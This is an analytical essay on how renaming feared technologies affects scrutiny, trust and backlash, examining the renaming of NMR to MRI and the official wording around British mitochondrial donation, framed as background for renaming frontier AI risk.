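# What past technology rebranding predicts about renaming frontier AI risk

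## Why technologies are renamed, and how to tell what a new name did

Rebranding is changing the public name of a technology, product, body or policy to change how people respond to it. Companies and governments have rebranded a nuclear site, a medical scanner, an oil company and treated sewage, usually after the old name had begun to frighten people or cost somebody money. Artificial intelligence now has new names too. Developers and governments speak of "frontier AI" (the most capable general-purpose models), "AI security", "responsible scaling" and, in the US executive branch since September 2026, "Super Intelligence". After a feared technology is renamed, regulators and reporters may scrutinize it less, the public may come to trust it for good reasons, or people may resent the attempt to manage them.

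One motive for renaming a technology is commercial, because stigma can be expensive. In the spring of 1989, millions of Americans stopped buying apples after CBS reported that Alar, a chemical growers sprayed on the fruit, could cause cancer. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1999) reports that growers claimed losses of more than $100 million. Seven deaths from adulterated Tylenol in 1982 cost Johnson & Johnson more than $1 billion, according to *Stigma Happens* (Slovic, Flynn and Gregory, 1994). A new name looks cheap next to such losses. Other renamers want to correct a misleading word or to name something that never had a name.

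### Four kinds of renaming

People use "rebranding" for several different acts. The simplest changes only the word. In *The Game of the Name* (1994), the linguist Steven Pinker mentions "garbage collection", which became "sanitation" and then "environmental services".

Sometimes a technology's name and legal definition change together. Suppose a ministry renames a treated waste "soil improver" and on the same day moves it from waste law to fertiliser law. Farmers who then buy it are responding to different permits as well as a different name. The legal move is a scope change, a change in what a rule or institution covers, and it can matter far more than the new name.

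A third act names a category that had no name before. In the United States, "brownfields" came to mean previously developed land that stands idle because people know or suspect that it is contaminated. Kunreuther and Slovic cite a government estimate of 130,000 to 450,000 contaminated sites. Such a label can attract attention, since insurers and legislators find it easier to deal with a class of things once it has a name. People then argue mostly about what the category should include.

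Finally, institutions and sites are also renamed. Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves* describes an American organisation that once had "idiotic and feebleminded" in its title, had removed those words by 1933, and after two more changes became the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities in 2007. To tell what an institution's new name did, one has to check whether its remit, budget or staff also changed.

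Any of these acts may produce an evaluative name, one that contains a judgement or promise, such as "clean" or "responsible". Like a descriptive name, an evaluative name can be inaccurate, but its owner can also fail to live up to it, and critics can use it as a standard to judge the owner by.

### What counts as a result

Scrutiny means outside examination that can have consequences: regulation, inspection, litigation, press investigation and independent research. Most of it leaves records, so researchers can count inspections per year, list an operator's legal duties before and after the name change, and look up lawsuits, newspaper investigations and published studies. One kind of scrutiny can fall while another does not. For example, a plant may be inspected as often as before while newspapers investigate it less. A fall in scrutiny is not always bad, because the hazard may have fallen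 too.

Warranted trust is trust that matches how safe and reliable the thing is, and that rests on evidence the public or its agents can check. This definition relies on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, between trust, an attitude, and trustworthiness, a property of the person or institution that asks for it. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, against 18% for journalists. Those figures are no evidence of how honest doctors are, because people often trust the untrustworthy (her example is the fraudster Bernard Madoff) and distrust the trustworthy (the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine). Trust benefits those who give it only if they place it well, though she adds that misplaced trust is useful to anyone trying to deceive others.

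A rise in survey trust after a renaming could be good or bad news, and the poll alone cannot show which. It has to be compared with a measure of safety, such as accident rates, doses, contamination levels or error rates. If trust rises while those figures stay the same, the new name has probably produced unearned trust. Behaviour is a useful second check, but O'Neill (2002) points out a limit in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. People who tell pollsters they distrust the water company still drink tap water, which suggests that they trust it more than they admit, but where they have no alternative, their behaviour is poor evidence either way. She asks instead for information that people can trace to a particular source and test.

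Jacovi (2020) gives a similar account for AI in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which treats a user's trust as trust that some explicit or implicit contract will hold. This trust can be warranted by the system's reasoning or by its observed behaviour. A name supplies neither, and at most can encourage people to examine them or discourage them from doing so.

Backlash is opposition that the renaming causes or strengthens. A protest outside a renamed plant might have happened anyway, so it doesn't count as backlash just because it came after the renaming. Better signs are complaints to advertising regulators about the new name, lawsuits challenging it as misleading, press articles about the change, and the owner quietly dropping the name.

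### Why a new name may wear out

The most common kind of failure is what Pinker calls the euphemism treadmill, in which a polite new word takes on the bad associations of the word it replaced. Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* notes that Sharon Henderson Taylor had already written of a "euphemism cycle" in 1974. Pinker writes that "concepts, not words, are in charge". The link between a word's sound and its meaning is arbitrary, so people learn the word by hearing others use it, and if others use it for something distasteful, they learn the distaste too. This is how "water closet" gave way to "toilet", then "bathroom", then "rest room".

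He also writes that we will know minorities have won equality and respect when the names for them stop changing. This test applies fairly well to technology. A replacement name that lasts for decades suggests that the technology no longer troubles people, or at least that they have stopped thinking about it.

The linguist John McWhorter, quoted in the Language Hat blog post *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill*, accepts the mechanism but regards it as healthy. He argues that euphemisms need regular renewal because thought changes more slowly than words. The process is less reassuring when a company renames a technology, because the company may need public goodwill only until it has planning permission. Even if the new name acquires bad associations after ten years, the company could have got everything it wanted from it in the first two.

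The other main theory concerns stigma, a lasting bad association that makes people avoid a technology or place regardless of its measured risk. Much of the research grew out of the plan to bury American nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. For *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*, Slovic, Layman and colleagues telephoned samples of about 400 people and asked for the first six thoughts that came to mind when they heard the name of a city or state. Respondents rated each thought from very positive (+2) to very negative (−2), and ranked the places by preference for purposes such as taking a holiday or opening a business. The idea was that a name calls up images that influence people's choices, often without their noticing.

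Their most vivid example comes from Goiânia, Brazil, where in 1987 two men looking for scrap metal sawed open a capsule of radioactive caesium from an abandoned clinic. Four people died. Hotels elsewhere turned away residents of the city, and hotel occupancy in the region dropped 60% for six weeks. Prices of clothing and other goods made there fell 40% after the first news reports, although nobody ever showed that any were contaminated.

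If a name does damage through the images it evokes, one possible remedy is to change it. In 1990 the publisher of the local newspaper proposed renaming Hanford, the site in Washington State that had made plutonium for American nuclear weapons, the "Gable Mountain National Environmental Site", because Hanford's reputation was "so poisoned in the region". The site is still called Hanford. Slovic and colleagues, who tell the story, regard stigma as a symptom of a more fundamental problem. For nuclear waste, they thought the problem was that the government was trying to put it in a state that had not agreed to take it, and they wanted Congress to require consent. Kunreuther and Slovic's later table of strategies for coping with stigma includes preventing accidents, building trust, educating scientists and the media, insurance, guarantees of property values and compensation, but not renaming.

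They also observe that some stigma is deserved. A restaurant with poor hygiene ought to lose customers, and renaming it would remove a useful warning. Nuclear fears also had some real grounds, including releases of radioactive material from military reactor sites.

On Pinker's account, a new name should gradually acquire negative associations through everyday use, whereas on the stigma account it may stay free of them for years and then acquire them within a week, when an accident or a news story ties it to the old images.

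### When the old name is part of the problem

Neither theory rules out success, because an old name can carry a false association that a new one may remove. The best-studied example is the old Japanese term for schizophrenia, *seishin-bunretsu-byo*, which means roughly "mind-split disease" and invites confusion with split personality. *Labeling effect of Seishin-bunretsu-byou, the Japanese translation for schizophrenia (2001)* reports an experiment in which students read a description of a patient with or without the diagnosis. The term itself did some harm, making the patient's image significantly worse on three of four items. A label of depression, attached to a different description, made no difference on any of them.

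In 2002, Japan replaced its term for schizophrenia with one that roughly means "integration disorder". According to *Renaming schizophrenia (2006)*, the share of patients who learned their diagnosis then rose from 36.7% to 69.7% in three years. Doctors had evidently found the old term hard to use with patients.

In newspapers, however, researchers at the University of Tokyo (2015) found that articles using the new term still tended to link the illness with crime, even though the old term had almost disappeared. They examined 22 million articles spanning nearly thirty years. This is roughly the treadmill Pinker described. A review of the Asian experience, *The impact of renaming schizophrenia on destigmatization*, finds the same split, with better attitudes and more willingness to disclose a diagnosis but apparently no change in media portrayal. It warns that changing the name alone may reduce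 stigma only for a time. South Korea changed its term in 2011, and *Data-mining analysis of media frame effects on social perception of schizophrenia renaming* calls the results of earlier studies inconsistent across countries.

The new name seems to have helped most in the consulting room, where the old word itself was the obstacle, and least in news coverage, where the association came from the events reporters chose to cover. If the same is true of technologies, a new name can remove fear created by the old word but will do little about fear created by the technology itself.

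### The missing comparison

All such readings are limited because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same technology, over the same years, under its old name. Slovic and colleagues met this problem when a critic took Las Vegas's growing economy as proof that the nuclear waste plan was doing no harm. They replied that growth could not prove this unless one estimated how the city would have done without the plan. Likewise, opposition that fades after a renaming may have faded because people were forgetting the last accident.

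The record also overrepresents failed rebrandings. People retell the public failures, but a successful new name becomes the ordinary word, and after a generation few people know there was ever another. Pinker's examples are biased in this way. They are words that somebody later replaced, so a euphemism that worked could hardly have made the list. Any collection of well-documented cases probably has the same bias, since people document what they argue about.

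A new name can come with other changes. Besides changing the term, the Japanese psychiatric profession produced a treatment guideline in 2004 based on a newer model of the illness. Disclosure nearly doubled over roughly three years that included 2004, so we cannot tell from the two percentages how much of the rise was due to the new name.

Researchers can partly separate the effect of a new name from other changes. The Tokyo researchers also tracked coverage of depression and diabetes to compare with coverage of the renamed illness. Other studies can compare countries that changed a name with countries that kept it, or check whether an outcome changed before the new rules took effect. Wording experiments, which randomly assign survey respondents different names for the same thing, isolate the effect of the name best. Ellison found among 1,621 lay participants that "bipolar disorder" was associated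 with less fear than "manic depression". But these experiments record answers on a single day, and answers don't reliably predict behavior. When the Nevada researchers asked directly, between 41% and 73% of people said that a waste repository would make a place less desirable, depending on what they would be doing there. The researchers considered those figures suspect and used the word associations instead.

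### Four questions

We cannot rerun history, so the best we can do is ask the same questions about every case and see which answers tend to occur together.

1. Who chose the name? A company with something to sell, a regulator, a profession and a patients' group have different reasons for wanting a new word. Pinker complained that a newspaper's style panel had apparently not consulted the people it meant to protect, some of whom preferred the old terms.

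2. What hazard lay behind the old name? The fear may have come from a misunderstanding of the word, from a real danger, or from a danger that was real once and that somebody has since reduced. This takes evidence from outside the naming dispute, such as accident records or measured doses.

3. What else changed? New laws, owners, safety equipment or management can each produce the effect that people later credit to the name. So can a change in what the name covers.

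4. What happened next? The answer should cover scrutiny, trust set against measured safety, and any opposition aimed at the name itself. It also needs a long enough period. A survey taken in the first year can catch a euphemism while it is still fresh, and a verdict from thirty years on can miss what the name achieved in the months when a permit or a vote depended on it.

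## Medicine: how nuclear magnetic resonance became MRI

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes pictures of the inside of the body without X-rays. Until the early 1980s doctors called it nuclear magnetic resonance, or NMR. "Nuclear" refers to the nuclei of atoms, mostly the hydrogen in the body's water. A strong magnet lines up some of these nuclei, a coil sends in radio waves at the one frequency they absorb, and the machine measures the signal they give off afterwards. Joyce (2006), in *From Numbers to Pictures*, compares this to a tuning fork that hums when somebody strikes another of the same pitch nearby. In a common hospital magnet of 1.5 tesla the frequency is about 64 megahertz, a little below FM radio. Knocking an electron off an atom takes tens of millions of times more energy than one quantum of these waves carries. The scan therefore uses no ionizing radiation, and it involves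 no radioactivity. The word "nuclear" misled any patient who took it to mean either, much as the old Japanese term for schizophrenia suggested split personality.

### Who dropped the word, and when

Published accounts disagree about when the name changed. The law professor Goldberg (2007), in *MRIs and the Perception of Risk*, gives the late 1970s in his introduction and the early 1980s later in the article. The later date is right, because Joyce, who interviewed four of the technique's developers, found that by the end of the 1970s the research teams had only just settled on "nuclear magnetic resonance imaging". They chose it over "zeugmatography", which the chemist Paul Lauterbur coined in 1973 from a Greek word for joining.

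The formal recommendation to drop "nuclear" came in 1983, from the American College of Radiology's commission on the technique. Part of its reason, which Goldberg quotes from a 1984 article in *Radiology*, was that the deletion might help in "eliminating undesirable connotations in the minds of the public".

In 1984 the profession was halfway through the change. Maravilla, Weinreb and colleagues (1984), in *Magnetic Resonance Demonstration of Multiple Sclerosis Plaques in the Cervical Cord*, wrote "MRI" in their text but gave their address as an "NMR Imaging Center". That September Steinberg and Cohen (1984) kept the old name in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Imaging Technology*, a report for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). An appendix to the report, *Manufacturers of NMR Imaging Devices*, lists the sites where each maker had placed scanners. Eight clinics that took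 one from the Californian company Diasonics in 1984 had the technique in their names. Four used "NMR", such as NMR Associates in Houston, and four used "MRI" or "magnetic resonance", such as San Jose MRI. These businesses needed patients, and half of them apparently saw no harm in the old initials, which already hid the word "nuclear".

Specialists in nuclear medicine were still writing "NMRI" at the end of 1985, and in January 1986 a chemist titled a magazine article *Biomedical Applications of NMR* (Roberts, 1986). So the change took roughly three years after the profession recommended it in 1983.

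### Frightened patients and rival specialties

The scanner reached American hospitals when the word "nuclear" was unpopular. The Three Mile Island reactor accident happened in March 1979, and in 1982 many cities and states voted on resolutions to freeze nuclear weapons. According to Joyce, prospective patients and people living near hospitals did not believe the machines were safe or unrelated to nuclear power, and some resisted their installation. American physicians and hospital administrators then promoted the new name. John Mallard, who led the research team in Aberdeen, told her that people associated "nuclear" with "bombs and wars and God knows what". Joyce does not count the patients who refused a scan or the installations that neighbours delayed, so it is hard to say how strong the resistance was.

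Radiologists may also have had a professional motive for changing the name. In the early 1980s it was unclear which hospital department would get the machines. Nuclear medicine, the specialty that gives patients radioactive tracers and records where they go in the body, had a good claim, because early scanners printed arrays of numbers as well as pictures and its physicians were used to the underlying chemistry and physics. Lauterbur recalled hearing that these physicians thought radiologists could not be trusted with the technique, since radiologists "just looked at fuzzy pictures". The American College of Radiology had spent a decade trying to win control of medical imaging for its members, and a name that dropped "nuclear" and added "imaging" suited that aim very well.

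It is less clear that the college acted for this reason. Joyce shows that radiologists benefited, but she cites no document in which the college gives rivalry as a reason. Radiologists would probably have gained control of the machines anyway. *The Relationship of Nuclear Magnetic Resonance to Nuclear Medicine* (MacIntyre, 1985) reported in August 1985 that nuclear medicine departments headed very few of the installations. Four months later the physicist Ter-Pogossian gave a technical explanation in a lecture to nuclear medicine specialists. They had hoped to use the scanner to follow chemical processes in the body, but only hydrogen gave a really strong signal. The pictures were therefore poor for tracing metabolism but excellent for anatomy, which radiologists knew how to read.

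### Did the new name make the scanner a success?

Hospitals wanted the scanner before its name changed. In December 1982 the physicist Leon Lederman cited a predicted market of nearly a billion dollars for the "NMR" scanner, in a letter to the *New York Times* that Goldberg reprints. Diasonics placed one scanner in 1981, none in 1982, five in 1983 and seventeen in 1984, according to *Manufacturers of NMR Imaging Devices*. General Electric had more than 500 employees working on the technology. By 1985 about 45% of the institutions that answered a survey of nuclear medicine training programmes had a scanner, according to MacIntyre. Goldberg nonetheless opens his article by calling the new name "the most important safety decision concerning MRIs", and adds that use has flourished since. By 2003 doctors worldwide were performing more than sixty million scans a year.

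This evidence all concerns hospitals and manufacturers, who knew what "nuclear" meant here. Patients' fears might have mattered more later, when scans became routine and doctors had to persuade millions of people to have them. Nobody tested whether the old name would have put patients off, so the best available check is to look at two neighbouring technologies.

Computed tomography (CT), which arrived in the early 1970s, builds its pictures from X-rays and so, unlike MRI, uses ionizing radiation. In 2007, Brenner and Hall estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Americans were having more than 62 million CT scans a year, up from about 3 million in 1980. Patients will evidently accept some radiation from a useful scan. But the name "computed tomography" contains no frightening word, so the growth of CT doesn't show how such a word would have affected its adoption.

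Nuclear medicine is the better comparison, because it kept the word "nuclear" and its patients do receive radioactive material. Some of them can set off radiation detectors in American cities and transport systems, and Diagnostic Imaging reports advice that doctors give them explanatory letters. The specialty did lose ground. CT rapidly replaced its brain scans in many hospitals, which MacIntyre explains by saying that CT was easier to interpret, showed more anatomy, and gave images at once instead of after two to four hours, and that most hospitals thought it too expensive to do both. He does not mention the specialty's name. *Toward Autonomy in Nuclear Medicine* reports that only a third of the physicians certified in the specialty made careers in it, and attributes this to hospitals hiring radiologists who could also do other work. *Nucleology, nuclear medicine, molecular nuclear medicine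 and subspecialties* (2005) records that specialists were still discussing what to call the field, but it survived with "nuclear" in its name.

The new name probably made conversations with nervous patients easier, and it may have sped up adoption a little. The scanner's usefulness seems enough to explain the rest of its adoption. The name MRI has not needed replacing in forty years, so it has avoided what Pinker calls the euphemism treadmill, in which a new name takes on the bad associations of the old one.

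### What regulators did

If the new name had reduced scrutiny, the effect should appear at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), among other places. The agency first put the scanners in Class III, its strictest category for medical devices. *U.S. federal safety standards, guidelines and regulations for MRI systems* explains that the maker of such a device usually has to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. The maker's choice of name made no visible difference. General Electric sold a "Magnetic Resonance" scanner and Diasonics an "NMR Imaging System", and the FDA required approval for later changes to both, as the entries *P830074 S007* (1986) and *P830053 S028* (1988) record. The FDA filed both under "System, Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Imaging", which is still the classification name in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

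The FDA did reduce its scrutiny of the scanners when it moved them from Class III to Class II, a change that FDA's *Guidance for Industry* dates to July 28, 1988. Since then a manufacturer has normally needed only to notify the agency in advance and show that a new machine is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. But the change came five years after the radiologists' recommendation and covered every scanner, whatever its label. FDA officials also kept "nuclear" in their own files, so it is unlikely that they relaxed the rules because manufacturers had dropped the word.

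Insurers and state regulators, who also had power over the machines, knew what they were too. The OTA report has separate chapters on insurers' payment policies and on state certificate-of-need programmes, which required hospitals to justify expensive equipment before buying it.

There was little backlash, and it came from specialists. European scientists and physicians complained to Joyce of "American silliness". One clinical review, *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance*, kept the traditional term out of respect for the field's founders. Lederman had wanted the public to know that the scanner came from basic research on the nucleus, and Goldberg thinks the new name made this harder to see. No patients seem to have felt deceived. When nuclear physicists considered dropping "nuclear" from their field's name in 1998, one of them, Jim Al-Khalili, cited MRI as a precedent. He also told Connor (1998),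 in *Scientists want to 'nuke' their image*, that many colleagues would object because the change would look as if they had something to hide.

### Magnets and gadolinium

The word "nuclear" described none of the scanner's actual dangers. The worst is the magnet, which in most hospital machines is always on. In July 2001, six-year-old Michael Colombini was lying in a scanner at Westchester Medical Center in New York State when somebody brought a steel oxygen cylinder into the room. The magnet pulled the cylinder into the machine, where it struck his head and killed him. In July 2025, 61-year-old Keith McAllister entered the scanner room of a Long Island clinic to help his wife up from the table. He was wearing a heavy metal chain around his neck. The magnet pulled him in, and he died the next day.

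Both the old name and the new one contain "magnetic", the word for the real hazard. It did not frighten people, presumably because most of them know magnets from refrigerator doors.

In 2002 the American College of Radiology published safety guidance that divides a site into four zones, from the public entrance to the magnet room, and tells staff to screen people before they enter the inner two. A 2005 technical standard introduced the labels "MR Safe", "MR Conditional" and "MR Unsafe" for implants and equipment. The labels helped but did not prevent confusion. *Standardized MR terminology and reporting of implants and devices* (Kanal, Froelich and colleagues) later found that users were often unsure whether they could safely scan a patient with a metal implant. The college's guidance also works only if clinics follow it. In 2025 someone wearing a metal chain reached the magnet, which screening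 should have prevented.

The second hazard is gadolinium, a metal that doctors inject to make some tissues stand out. Thomas's *Who were the real movers and shakers in MRI's early days?* dates the first published human images made with it to 1984. Free gadolinium is toxic, so manufacturers bind it inside a larger molecule. MacIntyre warned in 1985 that doctors would have to control the risk of it coming loose in the body. In 2006 European doctors linked some of these compounds to nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, a hardening of the skin and sometimes the internal organs that can kill people with severe kidney disease. In 2007 the FDA asked manufacturers to add its most prominent type of warning. Doctors began to check patients' kidneys and avoid the riskier compounds, and new cases became rare. In 2017 the FDA required a further warning that gadolinium can remain in the body, including the brain,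 for months or years, although it had not found that this harmed patients with normal kidneys.

### Was the renaming defensible?

Goldberg sees nothing intrinsically wrong with changing a name because the public perceives a risk, especially if experts don't, and he thinks the new name is in one respect clearer. But he argues that the scans carry risks that standard consent forms leave out. He is most concerned about research scans of apparently healthy volunteers. Some studies had found possible medical problems in as many as 20% of them. A few of these findings will be false alarms, which can lead to further tests that are riskier than the scan. Goldberg finds it ironic that doctors dropped the word "nuclear" in case patients wrongly feared cancer, and then had to decide when to tell healthy people that they might have it.

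The first half of his argument holds up well. The word "nuclear" misled patients about radiation, and removing it hid nothing they needed to know. Dropping the name Windscale, by contrast, obscured a British nuclear site's record of radioactive releases. Patients were right to trust that the scanner used no ionizing radiation, and anyone with a physics textbook could check this.

He is also right that real risks remained, but he underrates the danger of the magnet. He classes metal objects among the "more or less routine risks" that informed consent handles reasonably well, even though he wrote this six years after Colombini's death. A consent form can warn the person who signs it, but it cannot stop a member of staff from carrying in an oxygen cylinder, and a patient's husband may never see the form. He also doesn't discuss gadolinium, although the FDA issued its warning about it that year.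 But his subject was research on healthy volunteers, for whom a worrying finding on the scan is a far more common problem than being hit by a metal object.

Goldberg describes a 2003 workshop on neuroscience and law at which nobody mentioned any danger from MRI. He writes that an outsider might have thought a scan was about as safe as stepping on the bathroom scales. The friendlier name may have made the participants complacent, but it is at least as likely that they had seen many scans and no accidents.

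He also compares MRI with therapeutic cloning, which some supporters would rather call "somatic cell nuclear transfer". The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Patients who feared radiation from NMR were wrong about what the machine did, but many opponents of therapeutic cloning correctly understand that it creates a cloned embryo and takes it apart for its cells, and they object to that. The proposed name would leave out the fact they care about.

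## Medicine: "three-parent babies" and mitochondrial donation

Mitochondrial donation is a form of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for women whose mitochondria carry a serious genetic fault. Like therapeutic cloning, it puts a nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. But the genetic material comes from a newly fertilised egg, so the child is not a clone.

Mitochondria supply the cell with energy. They have their own DNA outside the nucleus, a small molecule with 37 genes that makes up less than 0.2% of the genome, and children inherit it only from their mothers. About one child in 5,000 is born with mutations in this DNA that can cause devastating disease, according to Newcastle Hospitals, the health service trust that runs the British programme. The disease harms the heart, muscles and brain most because they need the most energy, and it has no cure.

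*Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) describes pronuclear transfer, the method used in Newcastle. The clinic usually freezes the patient's eggs until a donor can provide fresh ones. Embryologists then inject a sperm into each of the patient's and donor's eggs, normally using the patient's partner's sperm for both. Eight to thirteen hours later, each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, one holding the chromosomes from the egg and the other those from the sperm. The embryologists remove the pronuclei from the donor's egg. They then take the pronuclei from the patient's egg and insert them under the outer coat of the donor's egg, with a viral preparation that makes the membranes fuse. The embryo grows for five or six days before doctors transfer it to the patient's womb or freeze it. Another method, maternal spindle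 transfer, makes the same exchange before fertilisation.

The technique's main known weakness is that transferring the pronuclei always carries over a little of the patient's cell fluid, which contains some of her faulty mitochondria.

### What each name leaves out

The term "three-parent baby" accurately conveys that three people contribute DNA, but not how much each contributes or that the procedure is meant to avoid a disease.

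"Mitochondrial replacement" describes the aim, but it suggests a complete exchange and implies that the mitochondria are what moves. The technique leaves the donor's mitochondria in place and moves the parents' chromosomes to them. Even The Independent's *Scientists accuse government of dishonesty over GM babies*, which was critical of the official wording, explained the technique as taking healthy mitochondria from a donor to replace the defective ones. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of the technique, uses the more accurate "pronuclear genome transfer", which few non-specialists would understand.

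The term "mitochondrial donation" brings to mind blood and organs. In 2014, BioNews, a news service run by a fertility and genetics charity, reported that the Department of Health placed the technique somewhere between organ donation and egg or sperm donation. The word "donation" doesn't convey that the donated material can be inherited. Unlike someone who receives donated blood, a girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

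American radiologists renamed NMR on a known date, but no committee did the same for mitochondrial donation. A 2012 ethics report still used the term "novel techniques". By February 2014 the Department of Health had put "Mitochondrial Donation" at the head of its consultation paper. Newspapers kept writing about three parents, so the official name never replaced the alarming one.

### From the first review to the first licence

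Britain already had a regulator for this kind of medicine, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which Parliament created in 1990 to license and inspect fertility clinics and embryo research. The HFEA convened a panel of scientists to review the techniques in 2011, 2013 and 2014.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, consulted the public on the ethics of mitochondrial donation. Its June 2012 report, *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders*, supported the techniques on balance, provided that researchers first adequately proved them acceptably safe. The HFEA then ran a public dialogue for the government, and the Department of Health consulted on draft regulations in 2014. The House of Commons science committee also took evidence and urged the government to proceed, according to a ministerial statement of December 2014 reproduced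 by Parallel Parliament (2014).

In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. Clinics could not yet offer treatment because the HFEA still had to decide whether the techniques were ready. According to BioNews' *Mitochondrial donation a triumph of scientific innovation and so much more*, the HFEA's last review before treatment began, published in 2016, recommended the techniques only as a way to reduce risk, and only for women whom preimplantation genetic testing (PGT) was unlikely to help. In PGT, a clinic tests a woman's own embryos and picks one with few faulty mitochondria. This cannot work if all her mitochondria carry the fault.

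Newcastle received the first licence in 2017, but each patient still needed separate approval from an HFEA committee, which publishes its decisions. The committee had approved 35 patients by July 1, 2025 (HFEA, 2025).

### The 2014 definition of genetic modification

The most serious complaint about the government's language concerned the definition of genetic modification. In its July 2014 response to the consultation on the draft regulations, the Department of Health accepted that the technique would change the germ line, the DNA that people pass to their descendants, but denied that this was genetic modification. It argued that there was no universally agreed definition of genetic modification in humans, and that people do not generally regard someone who has received a transplant, a blood donation or even gene therapy as genetically modified.

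The Department therefore adopted a "working definition" of genetic modification as changing the DNA in the cell nucleus in a way that future generations can inherit. Mitochondrial DNA lies outside the nucleus, so the definition excluded mitochondrial donation.

Lord Winston, a pioneer of IVF, thought the government's decision was right but its reason was bizarre. "Of course mitochondrial transfer is genetic modification," he told The Independent, and he pointed out that the change passes down the generations. He called the comparison with transfusions and transplants totally wrong and said that an honest statement might do more for public trust. His objection is hard to answer because a transplant patient's children do not inherit the donated organ, and inheritance was what made the new technique controversial.

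Ted Morrow, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Sussex, thought the government was choosing its terms to make the technique look uncontroversial. He also objected to the official description of mitochondria as mere batteries, partly on scientific grounds. Mitochondrial and nuclear genes have evolved to work together, and he feared that combining them from different women could harm the child. People who thought of mitochondria as batteries would have little reason to ask about this risk.

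David King, of the campaign group Human Genetics Alert, opposed the technique itself. He called the definition "clearly political" and said the government did not want people like him saying that it was legalising "GM babies". "GM" already had a bad reputation in Britain because of the dispute over genetically modified food.

The Chief Medical Officer, Sally Davies, replied that altering nuclear DNA, which she said determines personal characteristics, would remain illegal. She said the Department had agreed the definition "with expert scientists" and had been open about it by sharing it with Parliament. The Department was then asked in Parliament whether it had consulted three named scientists on its statement that the technique was not genetic modification. According to Parallel Parliament's *Hereditary Diseases* (2014), the minister answered that the Department had determined the definition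 in consultation with the Chief Medical Officer. He mentioned two of the three scientists, but only as members of the HFEA panel whose 2011 report was the basis for a separate claim, that the technique does not alter personal traits. He named no outside scientist who had helped with the definition. His answer gave the public no way to check Davies's claim, though it doesn't prove her wrong.

Other defenders made better arguments. Sarah Norcross, who directed the charity behind BioNews, said the technique moves whole DNA molecules without changing their sequence, so fears about tampering with genes did not apply. She was right about errors introduced by editing, but her answer did not address Morrow's worry about mismatched genomes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to exclusive in the Independent on mitochondrial DNA replacement babies*, Nancy Lee of the Wellcome Trust, which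 funded the research, said nobody had ever denied that the technique altered DNA. She said the government needed regulations that allowed mitochondrial replacement without allowing changes to nuclear DNA, and that the terms mattered much less than the scrutiny the technique had received.

The law did have to draw that line, but it could have done so without the new definition. The Act already barred clinics from implanting an embryo with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA, so Parliament could have made an exception for mitochondrial DNA without redefining "genetic modification". The new definition seems mainly to have let ministers deny that they were legalising genetic modification.

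The wording drew critical press coverage and questions in Parliament. When asked to include mitochondrial DNA in the definition, the Department said it had no current plans to revise it. This was backlash in the strict sense, because Winston supported the policy but objected to the wording. The government still won the vote.

### The Newcastle births

The first full results, published by Hyslop and colleagues in July 2025, cover 25 women who had eggs collected for the procedure. Of these, 22 reached fertilisation and 19 reached the transfer of pronuclei. Seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and another woman was pregnant. 20% of embryo transfers led to a pregnancy confirmed by ultrasound, compared with 39% for women who had preimplantation genetic testing (PGT).

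Some of the children carried a small amount of their mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, found none at birth in five of the children. In the other three, 5%, 12% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in the blood carried the mother's mutation, and levels in urine were slightly higher, up to 20%. The child with 5% had no detectable level in the blood at 18 months. Newcastle Hospitals says that these mutations cause symptoms only above about 80%.

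All eight were healthy at birth and were developing normally. Five had no medical problems afterwards. One had a urinary infection, and another had brief muscle jerks from the age of seven months that stopped without treatment. The eighth developed high blood fats, which a low-fat diet corrected, and an abnormal heart rhythm. Doctors were controlling the heart rhythm with drugs and had begun to reduce them.

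The Newcastle team doubts that the procedure caused these problems, partly because it would expect any such effect to be similar across the children. That argument is weak against Morrow's worry, since a mismatch would depend on each child's combination of nuclear and mitochondrial DNA. But ordinary IVF also raises the risk of heart defects, and the mother of the child with the heart problem had extremely high blood fats in pregnancy. Eight children are too few to settle the question. The team plans to offer assessments up to the age of five.

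Earlier research had also given reasons for caution. In about a fifth of the stem cell lines grown from such embryos, the mother's mitochondrial DNA had multiplied until it completely replaced the donor's. When researchers abroad used spindle transfer to treat infertility, one baby in six had mitochondrial DNA that was 40–60% the mother's. Those mothers did not have mitochondrial disease, but a similar rise in a Newcastle child could be serious.

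For this reason Mary Herbert, who led the laboratory work, speaks of "risk reduction" and says her team is still trying to achieve prevention. The Department's 2014 consultation paper had described techniques "to prevent the transmission" of serious disease. "Prevent" has fitted the results worst of all the official wording, but it attracted far less attention than "three-parent" or "genetic modification".

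The public also had to wait for this evidence. In May 2023, when the HFEA had approved 32 patients, it said it understood that Newcastle hoped to publish "shortly" (HFEA, *Mitochondrial donation treatment*, 2023). The papers appeared more than two years later. Until then, outsiders could read the committee's decisions but had no full account of how the children were doing.

### The United States and the clinics abroad

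American patients have had no comparable route to treatment. Since December 2015, ten months after the British vote, Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) budget to stop the agency from considering trials that involve embryos with a "heritable genetic modification". Macintosh (2026) explains in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* that a clinic needs the FDA's permission to offer the technique, so the budget clause works as a ban. The British definition would have left mitochondrial donation outside such a clause, but American officials applied the phrase in its ordinary sense, which covers any change that children can inherit.

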